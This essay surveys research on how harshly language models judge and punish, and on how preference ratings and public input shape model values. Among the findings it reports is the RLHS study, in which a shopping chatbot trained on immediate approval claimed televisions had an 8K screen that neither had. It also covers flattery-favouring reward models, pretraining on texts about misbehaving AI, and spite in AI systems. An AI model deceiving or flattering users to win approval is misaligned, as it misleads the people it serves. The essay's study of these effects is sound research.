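In an experiment in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could describe a lenient judge's reasoning without adopting it. The model read a well-known essay by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in which five fictional judges disagree about whether to convict trapped cave explorers who killed and ate a companion. It then predicted that, in a war crimes appeal, two of the judges would uphold the conviction, two would overturn it and one would reach no decision. But when Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide the appeal itself, using each judge's legal philosophy in turn, it upheld the conviction every time.

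Post-training then makes some of these voices more likely than others, and the wording of a request can do the same. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers steered Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, towards anger, and it assigned more severe punishments for the wrongs they described.

### What survives later training

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether pretraining text changes how a model behaves. They trained models that are small by current standards (6.9 billion parameters). Some models saw extra synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave, and others saw extra documents about AI systems that behave well. The documents about bad behaviour made the models misbehave more often in tests. The documents about good behaviour cut the misalignment score, which measures misbehaviour, from 45 to 9 percent. Post-training weakened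 these effects but did not remove them.

Since Tice and colleagues controlled the training text, they could show that it caused the difference. However, their documents described AI systems, so a model could treat them as a guide to its own role. A comment saying a burglar should go to prison expresses a person's feelings about someone else, and may not influence a model in the same way. To find out, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on more or less punitive text, give them the same post-training and compare the criminal sentences they choose.

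Evidence from older models is less direct. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) report tests they ran in 2021 on an early GPT-3 that had received little post-training. They asked it to summarise texts with clear values from several countries. Its summaries presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, as a case for immigration control. Its summaries of United Nations documents preserved the original values better. Johnson and colleagues attribute the changes to training data that were more than 93 percent English and largely American. This explanation is plausible, but they interpreted the summaries by hand and could not vary the training data.

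In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) told language models, the newest of them GPT-4 from 2023, that a defendant had committed first-degree murder, and asked them to choose a sentence. The models chose death more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English than when it was in standard American English, even though the prompts never mentioned race.

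When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 openly about African Americans, the models gave only positive descriptions. The researchers concluded that OpenAI's training on human feedback had hidden the stereotypes without removing them. A developer who asks a model only for its general opinions can therefore miss a prejudice that appears when the model decides a case.

### Models trained to give moral verdicts

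Some researchers have trained models directly on people's moral judgments. One source was "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. In 2020 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released Scruples, a dataset of 32,000 of these stories with 625,000 readers' verdicts. For a related dataset, Social Chemistry 101, researchers took situations from this forum and other sources and paid people to write short rules about them, such as that it is rude to ignore a friend's message.

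In 2021 Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues, also at the Allen Institute, used datasets like these to train a model called Delphi on about 1.7 million moral judgments. A user typed in an action and Delphi replied with a short verdict, such as "it's wrong". Reddit supplied many of the situations, but paid crowd workers supplied most of the judgments, so Delphi mainly learned the workers' quick reactions rather than the forum's votes. In the developers' own tests, people agreed with about 92 percent of its answers.

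After a public version of Delphi appeared that October, users soon found they could change its verdict by changing the wording. It rated committing genocide as acceptable if it made everybody happy. It also labelled a Black man walking towards you at night "concerning" and a white man "okay". Critics objected to the whole approach because an average of many people's judgments shows what people tend to say, not what is right. The judgments were also close to raw opinion, since most were reactions to a sentence or two by people who had no chance to ask what had happened or hear the other side.

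Training a model on labels that only describe the facts can make it judge rule violations more harshly than people do. Mammoth Times' *AI may issue harsher punishments* reports research led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on rules such as a ban on aggressive dogs in a block of flats. People asked only whether a dog looked aggressive said yes more often than people asked whether it broke the rule. Models trained on the descriptive answers found more violations than people did when they applied the rule themselves. Someone deciding whether a rule has been broken may make allowances that a factual label leaves out.

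General-purpose chatbots have largely replaced models built specifically to give moral verdicts, such as Delphi. Chatbot developers use preference ratings and written principles instead of one large dataset of moral judgments, and researchers now use the older datasets mainly to test models.

In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) used 450 situations from Social Chemistry 101 for such a test. They asked how the wrongdoer would feel, and what family and friends, acquaintances and strangers would do and should do about the act, whereas Delphi and similar projects had concentrated on whether an act was wrong. They compared the answers of 871 people with those of six models from 2025: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus and three smaller models.

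The models expected more punishment than people did, where punishment includes gossip, confrontation and avoidance as well as reports to the authorities. People thought strangers would do nothing about 60 percent of the time. The smaller models greatly overestimated how much acquaintances would gossip. When asked what others should do rather than what they would do, models shifted towards confronting the wrongdoer in person, while people still favoured restraint. Claude 4.5 Opus was a partial exception, as it rated the acts as less wrong than people did and did not predict some of the reactions that people expected.

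Online text could explain this, because people who see something wrong and do nothing seldom write about it. Rai and colleagues suggest that the training data contain too much moral outrage, and that post-training may also reward decisive answers or open condemnation. They tested only post-trained models, so they could not tell which stage was responsible. The human participants were also guessing how others would behave, and they too may have overestimated how much people punish.

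### A game about unfair shares

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had models decide for themselves whether to punish. Four models and 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults played a 60-round game as outside observers. In each round, two other players had earned 30 points together, and one of them, the divider, decided how to share the points. The split ranged from 15 each to 20 for the divider and 10 for the other player. The observer had 10 points and could either accept the split or give up between 0 and 9 points, a number set at random, to reduce the divider's earnings to nothing. The observer could not choose a smaller penalty and gained no points by punishing.

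The researchers ran each model 1,017 times, each time giving it the age, sex and psychological test scores of a different human participant. People and models rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, once after seeing the split and again after deciding.

All four models punished more often than people. Liu and colleagues report the difference as an odds ratio, which is a model's odds of punishing divided by people's. The odds of punishing are the number of times a player punishes for each time it accepts. If people punished half the time, their odds would be 1, and a model with an odds ratio of 11.7 would punish about 92 percent of the time. Each odds ratio should equal e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the coefficient from the statistical analysis, but one model's does not.

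| Model | Version released | Coefficient | Reported odds ratio | Odds ratio implied by the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | January 2024 | 3.55 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 2.46 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | March 2025 | 18.33 | 8.4 | about 91 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | May 2025 | 3.80 | 44.9 | 44.7 |

At least one of the two figures for DeepSeek-V3 must be wrong, because the coefficient makes it by far the most punitive of the four and the odds ratio makes it the least. A coefficient as large as 18 often means that a player gave the same answer almost every time, in which case neither figure usefully measures how much more it punished. Both figures still show DeepSeek-V3 punishing more than people, so the error does not affect the general result.

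People punished more as the split became more unequal, whereas the models' punishment rate jumped between 15:15 and 16:14, then stayed high and roughly level up to 20:10. With the models, someone who kept 16 points was therefore nearly as likely to lose everything as someone who kept 20, twice the other player's share.

The models were also less sensitive to cost than people were. People punished less as the cost rose, while the models' choices changed less and GPT-3.5 punished more. The two models that reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to cost than the other two. The models' weak sensitivity may show only that they had nothing to lose, since a model cannot spend points. The human players did not risk much either, because each point was worth a hundredth of a yuan.

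A second study tested whether the questions about feelings had affected the results. Both people and models punished more when they had to report their feelings, and the increase was larger for three of the four models than for people. People who instead did sums on the same grid did not punish more than before. Liu and colleagues conclude that models use something like emotion to make decisions. A simpler explanation is that after writing down a strongly negative feeling, a model is likely to continue with a choice that matches it. Either way, a question that draws attention to anger can make the answer harsher.

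### When models judge defendants

Sentencing experiments are closer to Ruth's burglar, but many measure fairness or consistency instead of severity. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on cases based on 1,100 Chinese court documents. They changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial online, and checked whether the sentence changed. The 177,100 versions covered 65 kinds of detail that should not have affected the outcome.

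Hu and colleagues measured three problems. Inconsistency is how often a model's sentence changes when the detail changes. Bias is a regular shift in one direction, such as longer sentences for men. Imbalanced inaccuracy means a model's sentences are further from the real ones for one group than for another. Suppose the real sentence is 150 months for both men and women, and a model gives men 100 months and women 200. The model is biased but equally inaccurate for both groups, since each sentence is off by 50 months.

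All three problems were widespread. Bias was strongest for personal characteristics, and newer or larger models were not significantly fairer. But these measures do not show whether models are harsher than judges, because a model that gave every defendant ten extra years could still be consistent and unbiased.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares the length of sentences directly. Every model tested gave sentences closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. Judges vary a lot, so a model could do well on this measure by always choosing a middling sentence. The result still suggests that, with suitable instructions, models can stay near what courts impose.

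People often choose milder sentences once they know more about the offender. Posner and Saran tested a similar effect with an experiment first run on 31 American federal judges. Each judge decided an appeal by a general convicted of aiding war crimes. In one version, the general regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation. In the other, he mocked the court and showed no remorse. The researchers also varied whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction.

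When the earlier ruling supported the conviction, the judges upheld it only about 40 percent of the time for the remorseful general, but always for the unrepentant one. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs with the remorseful general and in 24 of 25 with the unrepentant one. Law students had also mostly followed the earlier ruling. The general's character had no bearing on the legal question, so GPT-4o arguably applied the law better than the judges. In an ordinary sentencing hearing, however, remorse can be a legitimate reason for a lighter sentence.

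It was hard to make GPT-4o take the general's character into account. When Posner and Saran told it that sympathy influences real judges and should influence it too, its response mentioned his work for reconciliation but dismissed it. His character affected the model's decision only when it reviewed the case as a legal scholar. Posner and Saran say this brought the model closer to the judges, but by their own description it agreed more often with the remorseful man's conviction, the opposite of what the judges did.

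Results for later models were mixed. Llama 4 Scout, from 2025, was more lenient towards the remorseful general, and so was GPT-4.1 at one of two randomness settings. Gemini 3 Pro, also from 2025, showed no such effect, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher towards him at one setting. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the details about his character because it was given summaries of the longest documents. But those details were in the statement of facts and the lawyers' arguments, which it received in full.

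They also suggest that models have learned the official account of judging, in which judges simply apply the rules, because that account is so common in the training text. If so, models may be strict because they learned from writing about how courts should work, rather than from angry comments about criminals.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested 20 models, several of them released in 2026, as jurors. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed criminal cases, and a lawyer reviewed them. Each model played twelve jurors with different politics and decided each case with and without a statement in which the defendant apologised, asked for sympathy or justified the act. Wu scored verdicts from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the most serious crime.

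The statement usually didn't change the verdict, but when it did, it hurt the defendant about as often as it helped, or more often. On average, it made verdicts slightly harsher in 15 of the 20 models. Verdicts rose by 0.39 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.11 for GPT-5.5, but fell by 0.55 for Gemini 3 Flash. Stronger remorse led to milder verdicts in some models, including DeepSeek V4, and harsher ones in others, including Grok 4.3. Some simulated jurors treated an apology as an admission of guilt.

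Real jurors may do the same, and Wu cites earlier research in which emotional appeals backfired. The Irish television audience also did not become more lenient after hearing a long apology from the defendant. But these simulated jurors were deciding what crime, if any, the defendant had committed. An apology for a burglary gives the court a reason to shorten the sentence, but it also makes it harder to argue that the defendant is innocent.

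In Canada, Roberts and Doob compared a newspaper story with the court's version of the same case, but none of these studies repeats that comparison with models.

### Where models are milder

Models mostly oppose the death penalty. *MillStone* (2025) measured their positions on controversial issues and found that, on average, 82 percent of answers were against it and 17 percent in favour. In *Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models* (2025), two 2024 models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, opposed it in English, French, Spanish and Japanese. GPT-4o mini was less firm in Japanese, scoring −0.6, compared with −0.9 or −1 in the other languages, where −1 means consistent opposition. Japanese government surveys regularly find that about eight in ten people accept the death penalty, so even the weaker score is far from public opinion there.

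Models also convicted less often than people in *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, returning guilty verdicts in 21 percent of cases, compared with 49 percent for people. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, which appears to describe the same study, says that the cases involved sexual assault and that the models included GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024. These results don't show that models would sentence leniently, since a model might require stronger proof to convict and then punish severely.

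Some models even favour groups that have long faced prejudice. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, a 2026 study of six models, found that they recommended longer sentences on average for heterosexual defendants than for gay, bisexual and transgender ones. A model would probably not learn this by copying hostile comments online. Post-training that discourages prejudice may have overcorrected, but the result alone does not show the cause.

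Some models seem to oppose the harshest punishment as a policy but respond strictly to a particular person who breaks a rule. Ruth, by contrast, is milder towards a particular burglar than her general complaint suggests. The evidence about models comes from different models and very different tasks, so researchers would need to ask the same model both kinds of question to confirm the pattern.

### Why some researchers worry about spite

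A model can recommend harsh punishments without wanting anyone to suffer. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how advanced AI could cause very bad outcomes, is about systems that would want suffering. It defines spite as wanting, for its own sake, to frustrate what others want, at least in some circumstances. Vengefulness counts as spite if the system values harm to wrongdoers in itself, and not just as a way to deter them.

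Two powerful AI systems in a dispute would normally both have reason to settle, because a fight would destroy things they value. A spiteful system would have less reason to settle, because the fight would also harm its rival. It might also hurt others when it had nothing to gain.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes several ways that training could produce spite. Developers might reward systems for beating one another, so that a system can raise its score by harming a rival. Training could also favour spite because a reputation for it might make threats more believable. A system might learn spite from people who retaliate even when retaliating does them no good, or develop it as an unintended result of other training. The group suggests filtering out vengeful examples and rewarding systems for how well they do rather than how far they beat others.

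The group wants to keep some willingness to punish, because a system that never responds to bad behaviour would be easy to exploit. It is also unsure whether early training can reliably influence the goals of a much more capable system. The experiment by Tice and colleagues gives some reason to think it can, since the effects of pretraining text survived later training, but their models were small and the text was not about revenge. Tests of punishment in current models are also inconclusive, because a model that takes all the points from an unfair player may be applying a rule about fairness rather than valuing the player's loss for its own sake.

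## What do quick preference ratings record?

Preference ratings mostly record which of two answers a paid worker found more accurate, clearer and more useful. If one answer is harsher on an offender, the rating may also record the worker's reaction to that harshness, and the worker often knows little about the case. Training can then turn a modest majority among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

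### The rater's task

Companies that build the leading chatbots seldom publish their rating data. According to Lambert, the largest recent collections of human preferences released for training models are the HelpSteer datasets from the chip maker NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how raters produced more than 40,000 comparisons for one of them.

A rater reads a real user's request to a chatbot, any earlier conversation, and two answers from different models. The rater scores each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, and writes 50 to 250 words to justify the helpfulness score. The rater then says whether one answer is slightly better, better or much better than the other, and explains why in a sentence or two. Raters may look up facts online but may not use a chatbot.

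The instructions put overall helpfulness first, followed by correctness and clarity. Length and complexity usually count only as tie-breakers. None of the five scores covers whether an answer is fair or too severe. Raters have to skip requests for legal advice or unsafe content. A rater following these rules would probably skip the question if Ruth's burglar asked a chatbot what sentence to expect, but might well compare the answers if Ruth asked it whether burglars get off too lightly.

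All that writing must take minutes, so these ratings are less hasty than a click on a chatbot's thumbs-up button, which developers can also use as feedback. But the raters work alone, and nobody gives them a briefing or an opposing argument.

More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Of those who rated general questions, 57 percent were in the United States, 17 percent in Britain and 11 percent in Canada. Two companies, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and paid them. Scale AI bases pay on the project, the skills required and local living costs, while Translated pays its active raters at least the local minimum wage. Experts can earn far more. One recruiter typically paid lawyers $100 to $150 an hour to rate legal work for *JudgmentBench* (2026).

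### What happens when raters disagree

Between three and five people rated each pair of answers on a scale from −3 to 3. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. For each remaining pair, they averaged the three ratings, and they left out ties when they trained their reward models.

After this filtering, agreement between raters scored 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score is weak evidence of how often raters agreed before the filtering. For the previous dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that agreement tended to be low at first and reached 0.71 for helpfulness after several improvements, including keeping only the three closest ratings.

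Disagreement is easier to see when a dataset keeps the raters who dissent. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each item on open-ended requests, which have many possible good answers. Raters often split over which of two answers was better. Reward models matched human ratings less well when the answers were similar in quality and the raters disagreed about them.

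Whether developers should discard disagreement among raters depends on what they want from them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may apply the developer's views to cases the developer has no time to judge. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may represent the public and have some authority over how the model behaves.

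Disagreement among raters is mostly error if they are standing in for the developer, but if they represent the public, the developer needs to know when they split over whether burglars should go to prison. Wang and colleagues dropped pairs with large disagreements partly because they considered them "overly subjective". That is reasonable for a dataset about helpfulness, but applying the same rule to punishment would remove many honest differences of opinion. Their raters also could not be taken to represent the public, since the companies did not choose them as a representative sample.

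### How training turns ratings into behaviour

The usual way to turn choices into scores comes from work by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, as Lambert explains in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp(x) means e raised to the power x. If two answers have equal rewards, each wins half the time. The larger the gap between their rewards, the more often the higher-reward answer wins. Developers use this formula to fit the reward model's scores to the raters' choices.

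When they train the language model on those scores, they add a penalty for moving away from its starting point. A number called beta sets the strength of the penalty. *A-IPO* (2025) summarises the standard set-up, in which the starting point is usually a model already trained on example answers. If training reached its ideal end point, it would multiply the odds of answer A over answer B by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / beta), where r is an answer's score. A smaller beta lets the scores change the model more.

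An invented example shows how this could affect a model's view of punishment. Suppose raters compare two answers about a burglar, one recommending three years in prison and the other eighteen months. One group reads a short summary of the case, and another reads the full case. The model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and beta is 0.5.

| What raters read | Raters preferring the harsher answer | Reward gap, harsher minus milder | How often the trained model gives the harsher answer |
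|---|---|---|---|
| Case summary | 70% | 0.85 | 84% |
| Full case | 40% | −0.41 | 31% |

With the summary, training multiplies the odds of the harsher answer by exp(0.85 / 0.5), or about 5.4. At odds of 5.4 to 1, the model gives the harsher answer about 84 percent of the time. With the full case, the multiplier is exp(−0.41 / 0.5), or about 0.44, which lowers the harsher answer's share to 31 percent.

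In both cases the model is more one-sided than its raters. With a beta of 1 it would have matched them exactly, at 70 and 40 percent. Wang and colleagues used a beta of 0.01 when they trained models with their reward models. At that value, the formula implies that the model would almost always give the harsher answer after the summary and almost never after the full case. Real training stops well before that point, and a real model seldom starts with even odds. Still, a change in what raters know could change the model's behaviour more than it changes their votes.

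A drop from 70 to 40 percent is plausible. Roberts and Doob found a larger gap between readers of a newspaper story and readers of a summary of the court transcript, although they asked whether a judge had been too lenient rather than which of two answers was better.

### When people judge facts instead of conduct

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest real evidence that the way developers collect judgments affects a model's severity. The researchers wrote four sets of rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in a block of flats and guidelines for online comments. Each set listed three forbidden features. For example, a dog broke the code if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

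The researchers recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and aimed to pay at least $12 an hour. Each set of rules had 2,000 pictures or comments. For each item, 20 people who hadn't seen the rule said whether each of the three features was present. If someone ticked any feature, the researchers counted that as a violation. Another 20 people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer.

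The describers produced more violations than the people who were judging under all four sets of rules, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. People who were judging also ticked 11 of the 12 features less often than people who were only describing.

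Models trained on the factual answers were too harsh, and they also predicted people's judgments of violation less accurately than models trained on such judgments. The loss of accuracy was as large as removing between 50 and 95 percent of the training data would have caused.

This result concerns the question people answered, not how long they thought about it. Both groups saw the same items and gave their first answers on their own. The judging task generally took longer, but it included an extra question, and the researchers did not vary the time separately. Missing context did not explain the gap either. The researchers told a third group, also describers, what setting the features mattered for, such as whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", and their answers still differed from those of the judges.

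Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people are more lenient when judging whether something breaks a rule than when describing it, because a mistaken judgment can do more harm. Wrongly saying that a dog breaks the code may cause its owner to lose their home, whereas wrongly calling it aggressive only misdescribes it. So a developer who asks raters whether an answer "excuses a crime", and penalises every yes, could end up with a stricter model than one who asks whether the answer is acceptable.

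The experiment has limits as evidence about chatbots. The models were classifiers that sorted images or comments, the rules had nothing to do with criminal sentences, and the researchers recruited the groups in successive batches instead of assigning people at random. But harsher labels did produce a harsher model, even though both training sets contained the same items.

### Ratings that change with the wording

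Some ratings may not reflect any settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies Converse's idea of non-attitudes to AI training. The researchers searched two public datasets for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100.

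The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of the PRISM pairs and 36 percent of the PluriHarms pairs. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version of it 0.

Purely random answers would shrink the reward gap and make the model less decisive rather than harsher. But the less consistent half of the raters rated the requests as less harmful than the other half did, by 13 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 percent of requests.

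The steadier raters were therefore stricter, which is not what we would expect if better judgments were milder. Part of the link may come from the scale, because people who rate almost everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. Steadier raters also haven't necessarily thought harder, and someone can think a request is harmful without wanting to punish the person who made it.

### Flattery, length and neat lists

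Raters also respond to how an answer is written. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote chatbot answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more list-like or heavier on jargon, while trying to keep everything else the same. They then compared how people and reward models chose between the original and rewritten answers.

The reward models disagreed with the majority of people about 40 percent of the time. On average, people slightly disliked the added features, while the reward models gave higher scores to answers that had them. This may be partly because of the training data. In a sample of the comparisons used to train these reward models, when only one answer was structured as a list, raters had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. The reward models seem to have learned some mild preferences as general rules. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced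 the disagreement from 39.4 to 32.5 percent by adding examples in which the padded or flattering answer lost.

If raters prefer flattering answers, a model trained on their ratings could recommend harsher punishment to punitive users and milder punishment to others, because flattering someone who is angry about lenient courts means agreeing with them. A preference for long answers might favour leniency, because discussing an offender's circumstances takes more words. Nobody has measured how these preferences affect the sentences a model recommends.

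Asking people what they value doesn't fully solve the problem. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that people's stated priorities matched the qualities they perceived in answers. On average, though, those priorities had almost no relation to the text features the researchers had chosen to represent the same qualities.

Raters also sometimes knowingly set their own opinion aside. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites research in which people who thought they were training a system overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm. Ruth might want a burglar to serve three years in prison but choose the milder answer because she thinks a chatbot should be cautious. Her rating would then record her considered view of how chatbots should behave rather than her view of the right sentence for burglary.

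### Approval that people later regret

People usually rate an answer before they know how it worked out. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that such feedback gives too much weight to surface qualities and too little to results that take time to appear.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what training on immediate approval does to a chatbot that advises shoppers. Only the chatbot could see the details of the three products for sale. Another language model played the customer, chose which product to buy, if any, and rated the advice. The researchers scored the real benefit to the customer as −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a product with the feature, with the cheapest such product scoring highest.

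When the simulated customer rated the chatbot right after the conversation, training steadily raised satisfaction, but the real benefit to the customer fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K screen the customer wanted, though neither did. When the customer learned how the purchase had turned out before rating the advice, training made the chatbot more useful, and it correctly said that none of the televisions had an 8K screen. Real people also got better results from the chatbots trained with hindsight and were more satisfied with them. The training relied on simulated customers, and the chatbots were small models from 2023 and 2024.

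Real users sometimes approve of advice that may not serve them well. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example because the user had handed moral decisions over to Claude. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual. About 0.018 percent of all conversations contained signs, such as expressions of regret, that someone had acted against their own values. That is probably an underestimate, since people who regret taking advice may not return to say so.

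Hindsight would help people less in judging punishments than in judging purchases. A customer can check whether a television has an 8K screen. A rater could learn years later whether the burglar had offended again, and might then think better or worse of the eighteen-month sentence, but no later event can show whether he deserved it.

### Do ratings really teach moral views?

Defenders of quick ratings can reply that these ratings mostly settle questions of style and usefulness, for which a first reaction is good enough. People can usually tell at once whether an explanation is confusing, and a weekend of deliberation would not help much. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another.

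The reasons raters give support this defence. Wang and colleagues searched the written reasons for common keywords. About half of the reasons contained words about correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", about half contained words about clarity and format, and almost a third mentioned length or detail. Wang and colleagues did not search for moral reasons, so they would have missed any that raters gave, but the instructions gave raters little cause to write them.

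First reactions to controversial subjects are not always hot-headed either. The 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset came from 74 countries, chose what to talk about and scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning and nuance in an answer best predicted a high score, especially when the topic was controversial. If the same holds for questions about crime, ratings could teach a model to discuss sentencing more carefully than people commenting on news stories do.

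But in controversial conversations, ruder answers were more likely to rank first, although rudeness lowered an answer's score across all conversations. People who wrote rude messages also gave rude answers higher scores. A developer who records only the top answer could therefore learn something different from one who keeps all the scores.

The defence works best for datasets like NVIDIA's, which leave out legal advice and unsafe requests. Somebody still has to decide how a chatbot should handle those, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters contradicted themselves on questions of harm. Style and values can also be hard to separate, so raters' preference for a firm tone may also lead the model to favour firmer treatment of burglars. Outsiders cannot check how often this happens in commercial models because, as Lambert notes, they cannot trace a model's behaviour back through the ratings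 to the instructions.

### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to have trained one reward model on raw moral judgments and another on considered ones, and compared them. Balagopalan and colleagues changed the question raters answered, not how much they reflected. Liang and colleagues gave raters more knowledge, but about purchases rather than moral questions. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unclear whether removing inconsistent ratings would improve a reward model.

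*PrivacyAlign* (2026) used a method that could supply the data. Raters read about an AI assistant handling personal information and compared two things it might do. They submitted a choice and a written reason, then saw an AI-written analysis of what each option revealed and could change their answer. The researchers made raters commit first so that the analysis could correct oversights without influencing the initial judgment.

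Researchers could do the same with sentencing by giving raters a short news story first and the court file afterwards. Each rater would then give a raw judgment and a better-informed one about the same pair of answers. The researchers could train two otherwise identical reward models, one on each set of judgments, use them to train two copies of the same language model, and compare the sentences those copies recommend.

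## How have developers collected considered judgments from people?

AI developers have asked thousands of people how their models should behave, but have mostly collected votes or rankings rather than considered judgments. Meta's Community Forums came closest. They gave participants balanced briefings, a weekend to think and discussion in small groups, but they produced survey results rather than training data. The principles used to train the first language model based on public input came from votes on short statements.

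The main methods supplied facts, time and discussion in very different amounts.

| Method | Facts | Time | Discussion | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Instructions and an FAQ | About 38 votes each | None | A constitution and a trained model |
| OpenAI's collective alignment survey | Only the requests and answers | 5 to 20 requests, with written reasons | None | Proposed changes to OpenAI's rules |
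| Meta's 2023 Community Forum | Briefings, videos and experts | A weekend | Small groups by video | Survey answers before and after |
| Habermas Machine | None | About 15 minutes a question | Only through an AI mediator | Statements a group can endorse |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | None | One online session | With a chatbot | A map of which values people find wiser |
| Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment | Examples of an AI's behaviour | 16 to 18 minutes | With a chatbot | A reward model for each person |

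### Votes on short statements

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to write a constitution for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers chose 1,002 American adults to match the country by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because a pilot without the screening had produced poor data.

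Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. They could agree with, disagree with or pass on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and after thirty votes they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 per person, but that appears to be the number of votes per submitted statement.) They received no briefing on the arguments, and they could respond to a statement only by voting or writing another one.

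The researchers cut 1,127 submitted statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything a constitution could not achieve. One of the statements they removed was that the AI should report illegal activity.

Software then sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by "group-aware consensus":

Score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

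Statements scoring above about 0.72 went into the constitution. Suppose 90 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B had agreed that the AI should favour tough sentences. The statement would score 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and fail, even if group A were twice as large as group B and 73 percent of all participants therefore supported it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring limits the majority's power, since even a large majority can lose if the smaller group disagrees. The drawback is that the constitution leaves out subjects on which the groups are divided, which could easily include punishment.

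Huang and colleagues reworded the surviving statements as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on this public constitution and another on the constitution Anthropic was then using for Claude, and kept everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

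The two models scored about the same on maths and language tests, and people who chatted with both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. It was also more likely to answer factual questions whose answers some people dispute. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. However, it seems to have declined political opinion questions more often, probably because the public had asked for impartiality. If Ruth asked whether burglars get off too lightly, such a model might give her the figures without taking a side.

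This experiment shows that public votes can change a model. It doesn't show whether reflection would change the votes, because participants voted only once on each statement and no group received balanced information first. Huang and colleagues recommend more education and time for deliberation when a community has little experience of AI. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, although considered judgments would help most with those conflicts.

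### Rankings with reasons

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they could write their reasons in their own language.

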